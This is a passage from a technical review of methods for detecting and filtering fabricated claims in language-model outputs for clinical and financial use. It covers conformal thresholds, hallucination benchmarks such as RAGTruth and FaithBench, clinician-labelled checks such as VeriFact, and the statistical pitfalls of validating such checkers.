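2. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off above which every claim is supported. If three claims score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the one at 0.80 is fabricated, the cut-off must be just above 0.80. The supported claim at 0.60 is lost as well. An answer with no fabrications gets a cut-off of 0.
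3. Sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th cut-off.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below the threshold.

The proof relies on the fact that a new answer also has a cut-off that would make it safe, although nobody knows its value. If the new answer comes from the same population as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the cut-offs are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration cut-off, in which case the threshold removes every fabrication from the new answer.

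The argument holds for any score. Even random scores would meet the target, but the method would delete far more supported claims. The number of calibration answers limits how low a useful target can be. With 99 answers, a 5% target uses the 95th cut-off and a 1% target uses the 99th, the strictest available. Any lower target would need a 100th cut-off, which does not exist, so the threshold becomes infinite and the method deletes every claim. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 labelled answers.

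Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections: biographies, search-engine questions and mathematics problems. They scored each claim by generating five more answers and counting how many repeated it. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and about half of the claims were kept. For search-engine questions, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and roughly a quarter of the claims were removed. GPT-4 answered from memory, so the tests measured truth rather than grounding, but the calculation is the same for both.

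### Emptied answers

An answer with no claims contains no fabrications, so the method counts it as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that a high threshold can leave answers uninformative or empty.

This happened on a large scale when *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to systems that search up to three times and base each search on earlier results. With GPT-4o-mini, one set of questions and a 95% target, 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claim. But only 10.8% of answers had any claims left, and 78.5% of those were fully supported. At an 80% target, 79.8% of answers had claims left, and 76.9% of those were fully supported. The stricter target removed most of the answers and raised the fully supported share of those a user would see by only 1.6 percentage points.

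The small calibration set explains part of this. Each run used 30 calibration questions, so a 5% error target puts the threshold at the highest of the 30 cut-offs (⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30). A single fabrication with a high score can then set the threshold for every answer. The score was probably a weakness too, because it multiplied a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, which measures shared topic more than entailment. "Amlodipine 10 mg" is about as similar to a passage on amlodipine as "amlodipine 5 mg" is. The 78.5% is also a rough figure, because a typical test of 30 had only about three non-empty answers.

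Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, ran the same test on systems in which the model decides whether to search again. At a 95% target, across OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, 17% to 60% of answers kept at least one claim after filtering, and 89% to 96% of those were fully supported. For GPT-6 Luna on search-engine questions, filtering raised the share of shown answers that were fully supported from 65% to 89%, but the system answered only 17% of the questions.

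Filtering removes just as many claims in medicine. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, filtered existing answers to medical questions at a 90% target. Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 2% of the claims, while Noh and colleagues' method kept 50% and still met the target. Noh and colleagues' method combines scores from three language models and adds claims in order of score for as long as the product of their estimated probabilities stays above the threshold. This product estimates the chance that all the kept claims are true, which is the quantity needed for the 20-claim note. Mohri and Hashimoto's cut-off for an answer instead depends only on its highest-scoring false claim, so one badly scored claim can have a large effect.

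Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that a small entailment classifier matched or beat language models at scoring, using less than a hundredth of the computation. They also propose reporting three figures alongside the usual guarantee: the share of answers that still contain something, the share of these non-empty answers that are fully correct, and the share that still contain enough to answer the question. A vendor that quotes only the overall rate could be counting blank answers as successes.

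### Averages over patients and calibration sets

A 90% guarantee is an average over all cases. If notes are free of fabrication 92% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 72% of the time for the rest, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. That last tenth could be the patients with the longest medication lists. When Noh and colleagues tested Mohri and Hashimoto's method on medical questions with an 80% target, it produced fully correct answers to 84% of the questions with a low risk of false claims, but only 73% of those with a high risk.

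In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the threshold vary with features of the question, so the guarantee holds within each group the user defines, such as a medical topic. A guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. They also train a combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a 90% target.

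They also propose lowering the target when a question is hard. In one example, GPT-3.5 answers a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee requires deleting almost the whole answer, whereas a 63% guarantee leaves it almost intact. Their system picks a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level to the user. On medical questions, the levels ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well.

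Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed error rate. The objection is strong if the system releases answers without further checks, because at a level of 63%, more than one answer in three may contain an unsupported claim. A hospital could still use the reported level to decide which answers a doctor should read first.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold's true success rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. One hospital's threshold might work 94% of the time and another's 86%, and neither hospital could tell from its calibration data alone. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee formally holds for a calibration set of any size, inexperienced clinicians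 may rely on sets that are too small.

### Changes after calibration

The proof requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration answers, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Changing the language model can break this condition. Chen and colleagues calibrated thresholds on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to the outputs of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics problems.

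They also replaced between 10% and 50% of the correct claims in test answers with plausible false ones, as might happen if a new model fabricated more often. The share of fully correct answers dropped sharply. Adding a high enough proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

The mix of questions in the calibration set matters too. Noh and colleagues calibrated their method on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones. At a 90% target, only 82–88% of answers in the three risk groups were fully correct. They then resampled the calibration set to resemble the test questions, which raised the range to 89–94%. Resampling also cut the share of claims kept in the medium-risk group from 55% to 27%.

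In systems that retrieve documents, the search step can also fail. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, used conformal prediction to select the retrieved passages most likely to come from the right source. This improved answer quality by up to 6% on some collections, but conformal prediction's guarantee does not hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever works. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a failed search undermines the guarantee's assumption about the evidence, and that raising the threshold cannot compensate for an unreliable scorer.

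A guarantee on sensitivity, the share of fabrications that are flagged, is less affected by changes in the base rate. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how to set a threshold with this guarantee using only hallucinated examples. Given 99 known fabrications, each scored for how suspicious it looks, the system flags everything that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. A new fabrication of the same kind then has a 90% chance of being flagged, however common fabrications are. Finding the examples is difficult because, at a fabrication rate of 1.47%, a hospital would have to label about 6,700 sentences to collect 99 naturally occurring ones.

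### The labels behind the guarantee

A conformal guarantee applies only to what the calibration labels measure. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists judged ten AI-written reports for each of 97 chest X-rays and accepted 39.4% of the reports. Earlier conformal systems had used an automatic label that extracts findings from the AI-written report and compares them with those in the doctor's original report. This label showed no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.09). The best of 14 automatic measures, which counts clinically significant errors, reached 0.70. One reason for the mismatch is that the doctors' reports were poor references. The radiologists rejected 30 of those 97 reports too.

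The study then calibrated two methods on the automatic label, aiming for sets of reports that include at least one acceptable report 70% of the time. When radiologists judged the reports, one method reached 67% to 68% with about five reports per set. The other reached 75% to 76%, but only by including nearly all ten. When calibrated instead on the radiologists' labels for 77 cases, the second method found a usable threshold in only 3 to 6 of 100 random splits. Kontogeorgis and colleagues recommend reporting failed calibrations along with the results, because an average over the successful runs would hide them.

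Many studies use a language model to label the data. Rehman and Yeh had the same model write the answers and judge the claims. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) limits the expected share of errors among medical terms extracted from drug labels and radiology reports. For the drug labels, GPT-5-mini judged which terms were wrong, and the paper acknowledges that this may introduce systematic bias. If the labelling model misses a type of error, the calibrated threshold can let that error through while the guarantee still appears to hold.

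### Flagging instead of deleting

Deleting a doubtful claim from a medical note can remove a true fact, and if that fact is an allergy, the note becomes more dangerous. CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built at Stanford, leaves the summary intact and flags doubtful sentences for a clinician. It limits the probability that a document contains any unflagged fabrication.

Let k be the number of the n calibration documents with at least one unflagged fabrication at a given threshold. CARE chooses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while keeping (k + 1)/(n + 1) at or below the target α. With 99 documents, k can be at most 14 for a 15% target and at most 9 for a 10% target. The 10% target corresponds to taking the 90th of the 99 cut-offs.

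At the 15% target, 5.7% to 12.8% of test documents had an unflagged fabrication, depending on the collection. GPT-5 provided the labels, but Bedi and colleagues also compared the flags with clinicians' judgements on 46 documents. CARE flagged 88% of the fabricated sentences the clinicians had identified. Bedi and colleagues present 15% as a moderate target for the experiment, not a clinical standard. A hospital would probably want a much lower target for a list of discharge medicines.

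CARE handles omissions separately. It scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then shows the clinician the sentences that look important and missing. The aim is to show at least 85% of omissions on average, with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 0.05. The rule of three uses the same calculation.

When records are long, the guarantee requires clinicians to reread most of the source. CARE showed them 26% to 29% of the source sentences for radiology reports and consultation transcripts, but 62% to 72% in the three collections with longer sources. For one set of discharge summaries, that meant about 236 of 359 sentences. In a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews, coverage of omissions during the review rose with CARE from 50.4% to 79.0% without extra time, although the share that clinicians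 detected themselves rose only to 60.3%.

### A procedure for validating a threshold

The hospital or bank starts validation by specifying in writing the source, what counts as a fabrication, how it grades severity, and how many missed fabrications and false flags it will accept. It then draws a random sample of its own outputs, and at least two qualified people label them independently, without seeing the checker's scores.

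The sample must include outputs that the checker did not flag. In the example of 10,000 sentences, the checker flags 625 and releases 9,375. Suppose reviewers read all the flagged sentences and confirm 132 fabrications, then read 500 of the released sentences and find no fabrications. By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the released sentences, or about 56, could still be fabricated. The checker's sensitivity could therefore be as low as 70%.

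The next step is to divide the labelled outputs into a calibration set, for choosing the threshold, and a test set, used only once to measure the result. All sentences about one patient or company should go into the same set, because near-copies in both would make the test too easy. Bedi and colleagues split their data by document and then searched for repeat patients. They found few, and removing them hardly changed the results.

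Repeated use of a test set also inflates the measured performance. Rathmayr and colleagues report scoring about 944 configurations on their test answers. They estimate that choosing the best combination of settings on the same data inflated F1 by only 0.007, but they had 2,700 answers, and the inflation is likely to be larger for a hospital with only 100 answers.

Every figure needs a confidence interval. A checker that catches 54 of 60 fabrications has a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 96%. Hospitals and banks should also break down the results by severity and by type of claim, such as doses, diagnoses and dates in a hospital, or amounts, periods and names in a bank. If 12 of the 60 fabrications are doses and the checker catches 8 of them, its sensitivity for doses is 67%, with an interval from 35% to 90%. A hospital that cares most about doses needs to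 test more fabricated doses before it can rely on the threshold. For a system that deletes or blocks claims, the results should include how much supported content it removes and how many answers it leaves empty.

A threshold needs retesting after any change to the language model, checker, prompt, note template or search method. Later sections describe thresholds that failed when researchers applied them to new material. Small technical changes can also matter. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran a probe at a different numerical precision than in training, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

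*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor FlowX.AI, suggests testing each change on a fixed set of labelled cases, then on a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, while the old version handles the rest. Monitoring continues after the switch. The paper's example uses 50 labelled cases, which are enough to expose a serious failure but too few to confirm a low error rate. If 4 of the 50 outputs contain a fabrication, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 2% to 19%.

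## Benchmarks of annotated answers: how well detectors find unsupported content

A hospital or bank choosing a checker can first compare candidates on public collections of labelled answers. To build such a collection, researchers have language models answer questions or summarize documents, and people mark any words the source doesn't support. The researchers then score checkers against those marks. The models are not asked to fabricate, and Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *RAGTruth* that fabrications produced on request can differ substantially from natural ones.

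### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues' collection is now a standard test, partly because there are few alternatives. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) counts only two benchmarks in which people marked individual passages of unsupported text across more than one task.

Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six language models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, and collected 17,790 answers. Of these, 15,090 are for training checkers and 2,700 are for testing them. The test answers cover three tasks.

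| Task | Source | Test answers | Share with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Three web passages | 900 | 18% |
| Summarization | A news article | 900 | 23% |
| Describing a business | A structured record of a restaurant or bar, with customer reviews | 900 | 64% |
| All | | 2,700 | 35% |

Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked each answer independently, and a third review settled large differences. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a fabrication, but only 78.8% of the time on exactly which words were fabricated.

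The annotators followed strict rules. They marked a claim that a restaurant took credit cards as a fabrication if the source did not mention cards, even though the claim might be true. They also marked answers that treated a blank field as "no", for example by saying that a bar had no Wi-Fi. The second rule would suit medical records, where a blank allergy field does not mean that the patient has no allergies. Both kinds of case are tagged, so users with different rules can redo the count.

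In the first tests, GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers with a fabrication, but only 46.9% of its flags were correct. It flagged almost every description of a business. Its F1 on that task was 0.783, about what flagging everything would score, because 64% of the answers were bad. Across all three tasks, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.52, while a Llama 2 model that Niu and colleagues trained on the collection reached 0.787. Progress on this measure has since been modest. The best F1 in the October 2026 study of probes by Rathmayr and colleagues is 0.820, and they cite a 2024 system that had already reached 0.839.

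### LLM-AggreFact and FaithBench

LLM-AggreFact, also from 2024, combines 11 collections of human-labelled claims, including RAGTruth, and averages a checker's balanced accuracy over them. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for a system that combines three commercial models and is sold by a company they founded. This matches the best result on the public leaderboard in November 2026. The next five systems are within one percentage point of one another, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide, so the ranking is weak evidence of which system is more accurate.

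Models with similar balanced accuracy can also make different errors. On a sample of the claims, one of the three models accepted 89.5% of the supported claims and caught 67.8% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78.7%. Another accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%, for a balanced accuracy of 79.6%. The first would let through many more fabrications, while the second would interrupt staff more often.

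Balanced accuracy also does not show the effect of a low base rate. In the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore catches 90.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 15.1% of the supported ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. But about 1,150 of its flags are correct and 2,280 are false, so its precision is 34%.

The part of LLM-AggreFact that most resembles clinical notes consists of full news articles, each paired with a summary of several sentences that is typically right except for one detail. GauntletScore has the best published balanced accuracy on this part, but it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported claims.

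*FaithBench* is deliberately hard, using 75 articles on which earlier checkers often disagreed, each summarized by ten models, including GPT-4o. In 2024 the checkers tested on it had balanced accuracies of 45% to 58%, close to guessing. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out the ambiguous summaries, and OpenAI's o3-mini then reached 68.8%. It reached 84.0% when it was also shown nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations. A hospital could not use this method on a new consultation, because it would not have nine other annotated notes about that consultation.

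### Probes on a model that only reads the answer

Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes on RAGTruth, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. They then took a weighted average of the best probe's score and that of LettuceDetect, a checker that marks unsupported words. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.924 and, at a threshold of 0.5, an F1 of 0.820, while LettuceDetect alone had an AUROC of 0.864 and an F1 of 0.792. Adding the probe helped most on summaries, where LettuceDetect is weakest. However, they chose the weights using the test answers, and equal weights would have given an F1 of 0.804.

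Like the probe alone, the blend does much worse at a threshold of 0.5 when fabrications are rare. Its F1 fell to between 0.56 and 0.58 on the answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which contain a fabrication. Across the whole collection, however, no other threshold would have raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.006. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that threshold behaviour is weaker than the pooled figures suggest, and that an organisation with a different base rate must set its own threshold.

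Many current systems probably have a lower base rate than RAGTruth's 35%. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which an automated checker flagged fabrications in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries by the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Pooling the tasks and models also inflates the AUROC. The blend's 0.924 drops to 0.901 when calculated separately for each task and averaged, and to 0.896 when calculated separately for each of the six models and averaged. Some tasks produce far more fabrications than others, so a checker can raise its pooled AUROC just by recognising the task. A rule that ranked every description of a business as more suspicious than every other answer, without reading any of them, would have an AUROC of about 0.72 on the pooled test set but 0.5 within each task.

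A checker's performance also depends on whether it receives whole answers or single claims. Rathmayr and colleagues gave whole answers to MiniCheck, a small entailment checker, and its AUROC on individual tasks ranged from 0.490 to 0.605. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that the same checker, judging one claim at a time, scored 0.950 on RAGTruth's question-answering task and 0.708 and 0.723 on the other two tasks. These figures are rough because the validation set had only 120 answers.

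### Why a high AUROC can fail at a fixed threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but which answers a threshold flags depends on the scores' actual values. In the invented example below, a checker estimates the probability that each of ten answers at each site contains a fabrication. Two of the ten do at each site, and the system flags answers that score 0.5 or more.

| Site | Scores of the 2 fabricated answers | Scores of the 8 supported answers | AUROC | Fabrications caught | False flags |
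|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clinic A | 0.42, 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinic B | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The system scores every fabricated answer above every other answer at all three sites. Scores at clinic A are lower than on the benchmark, perhaps because the notes are written in a different style, and the system misses both fabrications. Scores at clinic B are higher than on the benchmark, and the system flags every answer. A threshold of 0.35 at clinic A and 0.85 at clinic B would perfectly separate the fabricated answers from the rest, but each clinic needs its own calibration set to find its threshold.

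Even if the scores do not shift, a few false flags can outnumber rare fabrications. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev, a model that answers set questions with probabilities, on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth. The AUROC was 0.976, but the F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.522, because just 12 of the items were positive. A detector would get that F1 by catching all 12 and wrongly flagging 22 others.

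### Matching values and the promise of zero hallucination

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, the July 2026 paper from FlowX.AI, proposes checking values without a language model. Software searches the source for each value in the output, first for an exact match and then for an approximate one, and checks that related figures add up. In the paper's example, an invoice total is €1,234.56 but the model returns €1,243.56. The wrong figure has a valid format and a plausible size, but it does not match the source, so its score falls from 1 to about 0.3.

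Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method on RAGTruth. They chose the threshold with the best F1 on the training answers and applied it unchanged to the test answers, which is a fair test of how well it transfers. The sensitivity was 84.2%, the precision 41.5% and the AUROC 0.640.

These figures imply that the method flagged about 1,910 of the 2,700 answers, including 64% of those without a fabrication. Of the roughly 790 answers it would have released, about 150 (19%) contained a fabrication. The choice of threshold is part of the problem, because flagging most answers is the easiest way to get a high F1 when a score ranks answers poorly and many of them contain fabrications.

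On text based on structured records, the method's F1 was 0.776, slightly below the 0.783 that flagging every answer would have given. It wrongly flagged about 91% of the sound descriptions, and its AUROC was 0.667. The paper nevertheless calls the method a strong detector for this kind of text. On news summaries, it caught only 47.5% of the answers that contained a fabrication.

Răduță and colleagues accept that any model can fabricate, and define the "zero hallucination" of their title as a system in which no fabrication reaches the user "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected". The value check alone fails this standard. FlowX.AI's full design adds an LLM judge, human review and monitoring, but the paper reports no test of the complete system. LLM judges alone did much better than value matching, with AUROCs of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging each judge's score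 with the matching score slightly lowered its AUROC.

Răduță and colleagues argue that layers of checks can bring the number of escaped fabrications close to zero, though they acknowledge that some will still get through. They reason that the share that escapes is the product of what each layer misses. This is true only if the layers miss different fabrications, which the tests do not measure. Layers also add false flags. A system that held back everything the value check flagged would withhold 71% of the answers before any other check ran.

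### Attention scores for clinical summaries

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, score how well a summary is grounded in its source using the attention weights of the model that writes it. These weights determine how much the model draws on each part of the preceding text as it writes each word. For each word, their system, ClinTrace, averages the weights across the model, adds them up for each source sentence and keeps the highest total. It then combines these totals across each summary sentence into a grounding score. They reason that a supported sentence draws heavily on one part of the source, while a fabricated sentence draws a little on many parts.

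Yan and colleagues tested the score on summaries of 1,662 doctor–patient dialogues and 1,603 chest X-ray reports. The AUROC was 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, and 0.586 for Qwen3-8B, a general model. They credit the medical training, but other differences between the two models could also explain the gap. For each model, they also chose the best of six ways to combine the word scores, using the same data they tested on. Averaging worked best for HuatuoGPT but gave an AUROC of only 0.518 for Qwen3.

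A simpler score, the similarity in meaning between a summary sentence and the closest source sentence, did about as well as the attention score for HuatuoGPT (0.764) and better for Qwen3 (0.697). The attention score takes almost no computation, but a hospital that changed its summarizing model could lose most of the score's benefit.

For HuatuoGPT, withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the supported share from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of the original 3,000 sentences, 1,150 lacked full support, and about 660 of these were among the 2,400 that remained, so the threshold removed only about 43% of them.

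The labels in this study came from an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, so the AUROC measures agreement with another model. Yan and colleagues checked the judge's labels by hand on 100 sentences and warn that the judge may be biased on clinical text with negation or subtle reasoning.

### Missing marks and lenient annotators

Human labels also contain errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other researchers re-annotated 408 of RAGTruth's test answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. A checker that flags a fabrication the original annotators missed is scored as raising a false alarm, while a checker that also misses it is not penalized.

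Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for nearly the whole test set. A language model flagged 1,546 answers where its labels differed from the originals, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the originals. Against them, Vectara's commercial checker, at its recommended threshold of 0.5, had a precision of 89% but detected only 61% of the answers with a fabrication. On the 408 re-annotated answers it detected 27%. Yu and colleagues' own checker detected 92% on the revised test set, with a precision of 78%, and 72% on the 408 answers, with a precision of 85%. The revised labels may favour this checker, because it relies on a language model and a language model was also used to select which labels to review.

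Some benchmarks have only one human verdict for each summary. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence should fail the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply that rule. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then compared the human verdicts with each summary's lowest and average sentence scores. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts were closer to the average for all five models, and on the other two for three of the five. The researchers also read 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed, and found 61 unsupported. A checker that averages its claim scores can therefore agree well with human labels and still pass the amlodipine note with its invented dose.

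Annotators also differ on how to treat true additions. FaithBench has a separate label, "benign", for content missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. The judge that reached 84.0% flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with this label. Those flags would be correct under RAGTruth's rules but false alarms under a more lenient rule. Tamber and colleagues left the benign summaries out of the score.

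RAGTruth's answers come from models that are now three years old. Niu and colleagues found that checkers caught obvious fabrications more easily than subtle ones, so if newer models make subtler errors, the published scores overstate how well checkers would do on their answers. The benchmark's source texts are also short compared with a hospital record or an annual report, and cover everyday questions, news and restaurants. Rathmayr and colleagues do not claim that their results hold in medicine or finance.

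## Clinicians' labels: checking medical claims against records and drug information

Checking a hospital summary requires searching a record of dozens of notes and knowing enough medicine to interpret them. Chung and colleagues at Stanford University built VeriFact to automate this search, and had 25 clinicians hand-label the claims that VeriFact checked. They released the work as a preprint in January 2025 and published it in the journal *NEJM AI* that December.

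### How VeriFact checks a summary

VeriFact's test material is the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. Chung and colleagues took 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. For each patient they used two summaries, the doctor's original and one that Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, wrote from the notes of that stay. Both are checked against the rest of the patient's record, typically about 25 notes averaging 375 words each.

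VeriFact first splits the summary, either into sentences or into smaller claims of one fact each. In the preprint's example, the opening sentence about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct becomes nine small claims, and the whole six-sentence summary becomes 30. VeriFact splits the record the same way and stores the pieces as facts. For each claim, it searches these facts by meaning and by shared words, re-ranks the results with another model and keeps up to 50. Llama, now prompted as a judge, compares the claim with the facts kept and returns a label and a reason.

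Each claim gets one of three labels. "Supported" means the record fully supports the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or supports only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record does not mention it. If the record names amlodipine without a dose, the claim "she takes amlodipine 10 mg" is only partly supported, so it should be labelled Not Supported. A claimed penicillin allergy is Not Addressed if the record lists only allergies to latex and another antibiotic.

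VeriFact then reports the percentage of claims with each label. In the bile duct example, 27 of the 30 claims are Supported, two are Not Supported and one is Not Addressed. One Not Supported claim is that doctors put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes give a procedure as the reason. The other is that the patient has a history of heart muscle disease. The judge's stated reason for that label is that the retrieved facts do not mention the disease. Under VeriFact's definitions, that should make the claim Not Addressed.

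Chung and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide whether software should accept a draft or revise it before a clinician sees it. Because the percentage is an average, this summary would pass a 90% threshold even though it gives the wrong reason for the breathing tube.

### Agreement with the clinicians

The preprint's dataset has 13,290 claims. Three clinicians labelled each claim using the same notes as VeriFact, without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written the text. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. All the clinicians were authors of the study. The majority label became the reference, and further clinicians settled the 478 claims on which all three differed.

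The table compares how often two clinicians agreed with each other and how often VeriFact, at its best settings, agreed with the reference.

| Text | Unit | Two clinicians | VeriFact and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Small claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model-written | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written | Small claims | 73.3% | 65% |
| Doctor-written | Sentences | 66.6% | 67% |

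The best figure rose slightly, to 93.2%, in the later *NEJM AI* version, according to a trade news report, HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the data release that accompanies the published study, contains 13,070 claims and adds verdicts from Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models used as judges.

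Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% agreement with clinicians to the 88.5% agreement between clinicians, and suggest that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability" to check text against a record. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for small claims, on which VeriFact reached only 88.8%. The comparison also favors VeriFact because it was compared with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, while each clinician was compared with a single colleague.

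A rough calculation allows VeriFact to be compared with a single clinician. If clinicians err independently and choose between two labels, 88.5% agreement between pairs means that each is right about 94% of the time. A clinician from outside the panel would then match the panel's majority on about 93% of small claims. The same calculation gives about 90% for sentences. On these estimates, VeriFact did slightly better than a typical clinician on sentences and worse on small claims. VeriFact's figures also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, chosen using the same labels that were used to score them.

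### Why high agreement can hide missed fabrications

Most claims in the model-written summaries were supported. The preprint gives the clinicians' agreement both as a plain percentage and corrected for chance. Together, these figures imply that at least nine in ten of their labels on small model-written claims were Supported. A program that labelled every claim Supported would therefore agree with the reference about as often as VeriFact does, but would catch no fabrications.

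Suppose clinicians label 70 of 1,000 claims as unsupported, and two checkers each agree with the clinicians on 888 claims, or 88.8%. The first checker misses 14 of the 70 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 98 supported ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 36%. The second misses 56 and wrongly flags 56, so its sensitivity and precision are both 20%. The second checker would be of little use to a hospital, even though its agreement rate is the same.

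VeriFact's sensitivity and precision on the unsupported labels would settle this, but the preprint plots them in a chart and does not state the values in its text. It does report that VeriFact recognises supported claims well and often labels claims Not Supported where clinicians label them Not Addressed. At the settings in the chart, VeriFact labelled no model-written sentences Not Addressed.

A different checker trained on the same clinicians' labels had trouble identifying the rare Not Supported claims. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter medical language model on claims about 72 of the patients. They then examined its most confident Not Supported flags on 895 claims about eight other patients, of which about 8% were Not Supported. The flags had a precision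 of about 29% and a sensitivity of about 18%, which corresponds to about 45 flags, 13 of them correct, and 59 Not Supported claims left unflagged.

These figures do not measure VeriFact, which uses a much larger judge. The setting was deliberately strict: the checker flagged a claim only when it scored Not Supported clearly above the other labels. A looser setting would catch more. Flagged claims were 3.6 times as likely to be Not Supported as the average claim, but most flags were false.

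Flags this unreliable cannot justify deleting a sentence, but Liu and colleagues used them to train a model to write more faithful summaries. They had the model write eight summaries from the same notes, used the checker to pick a better and a worse one of similar length, and trained the model to prefer the better one. The checker's errors on single claims partly cancel out when a comparison adds up many claims. The share of claims that GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, labelled Not Supported fell from 11.6% to 6.4%. In 100 blind judgements of faithfulness, two researchers preferred the trained model's summary 56 times and the original model's 18 times.

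The same study shows that the effect of a rule for releasing summaries can depend heavily on the checker. Liu and colleagues ran their own checker and GPT-4o on 20,071 claims from summaries about 1,000 further patients. For the original model's summaries, their checker labelled 1.9% of claims Not Supported and GPT-4o labelled 11.2%. A hospital that held back every summary with at least one such claim would hold back 17.8% of these summaries using Liu and colleagues' checker and 58.5% using GPT-4o. The two checkers received different excerpts from the records, which may explain part of the gap, and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly. No clinicians labelled these claims, so the study cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

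### Disagreement among the clinicians

A checker's sensitivity also depends on the labels that define a fabrication. For small claims written by a model, agreement between clinicians was only 34.0% when at least one clinician chose "Not Supported", compared with 88.7% when at least one chose "Supported". Agreement on "Not Supported" was between 31% and 33% for sentences and for doctor-written text.

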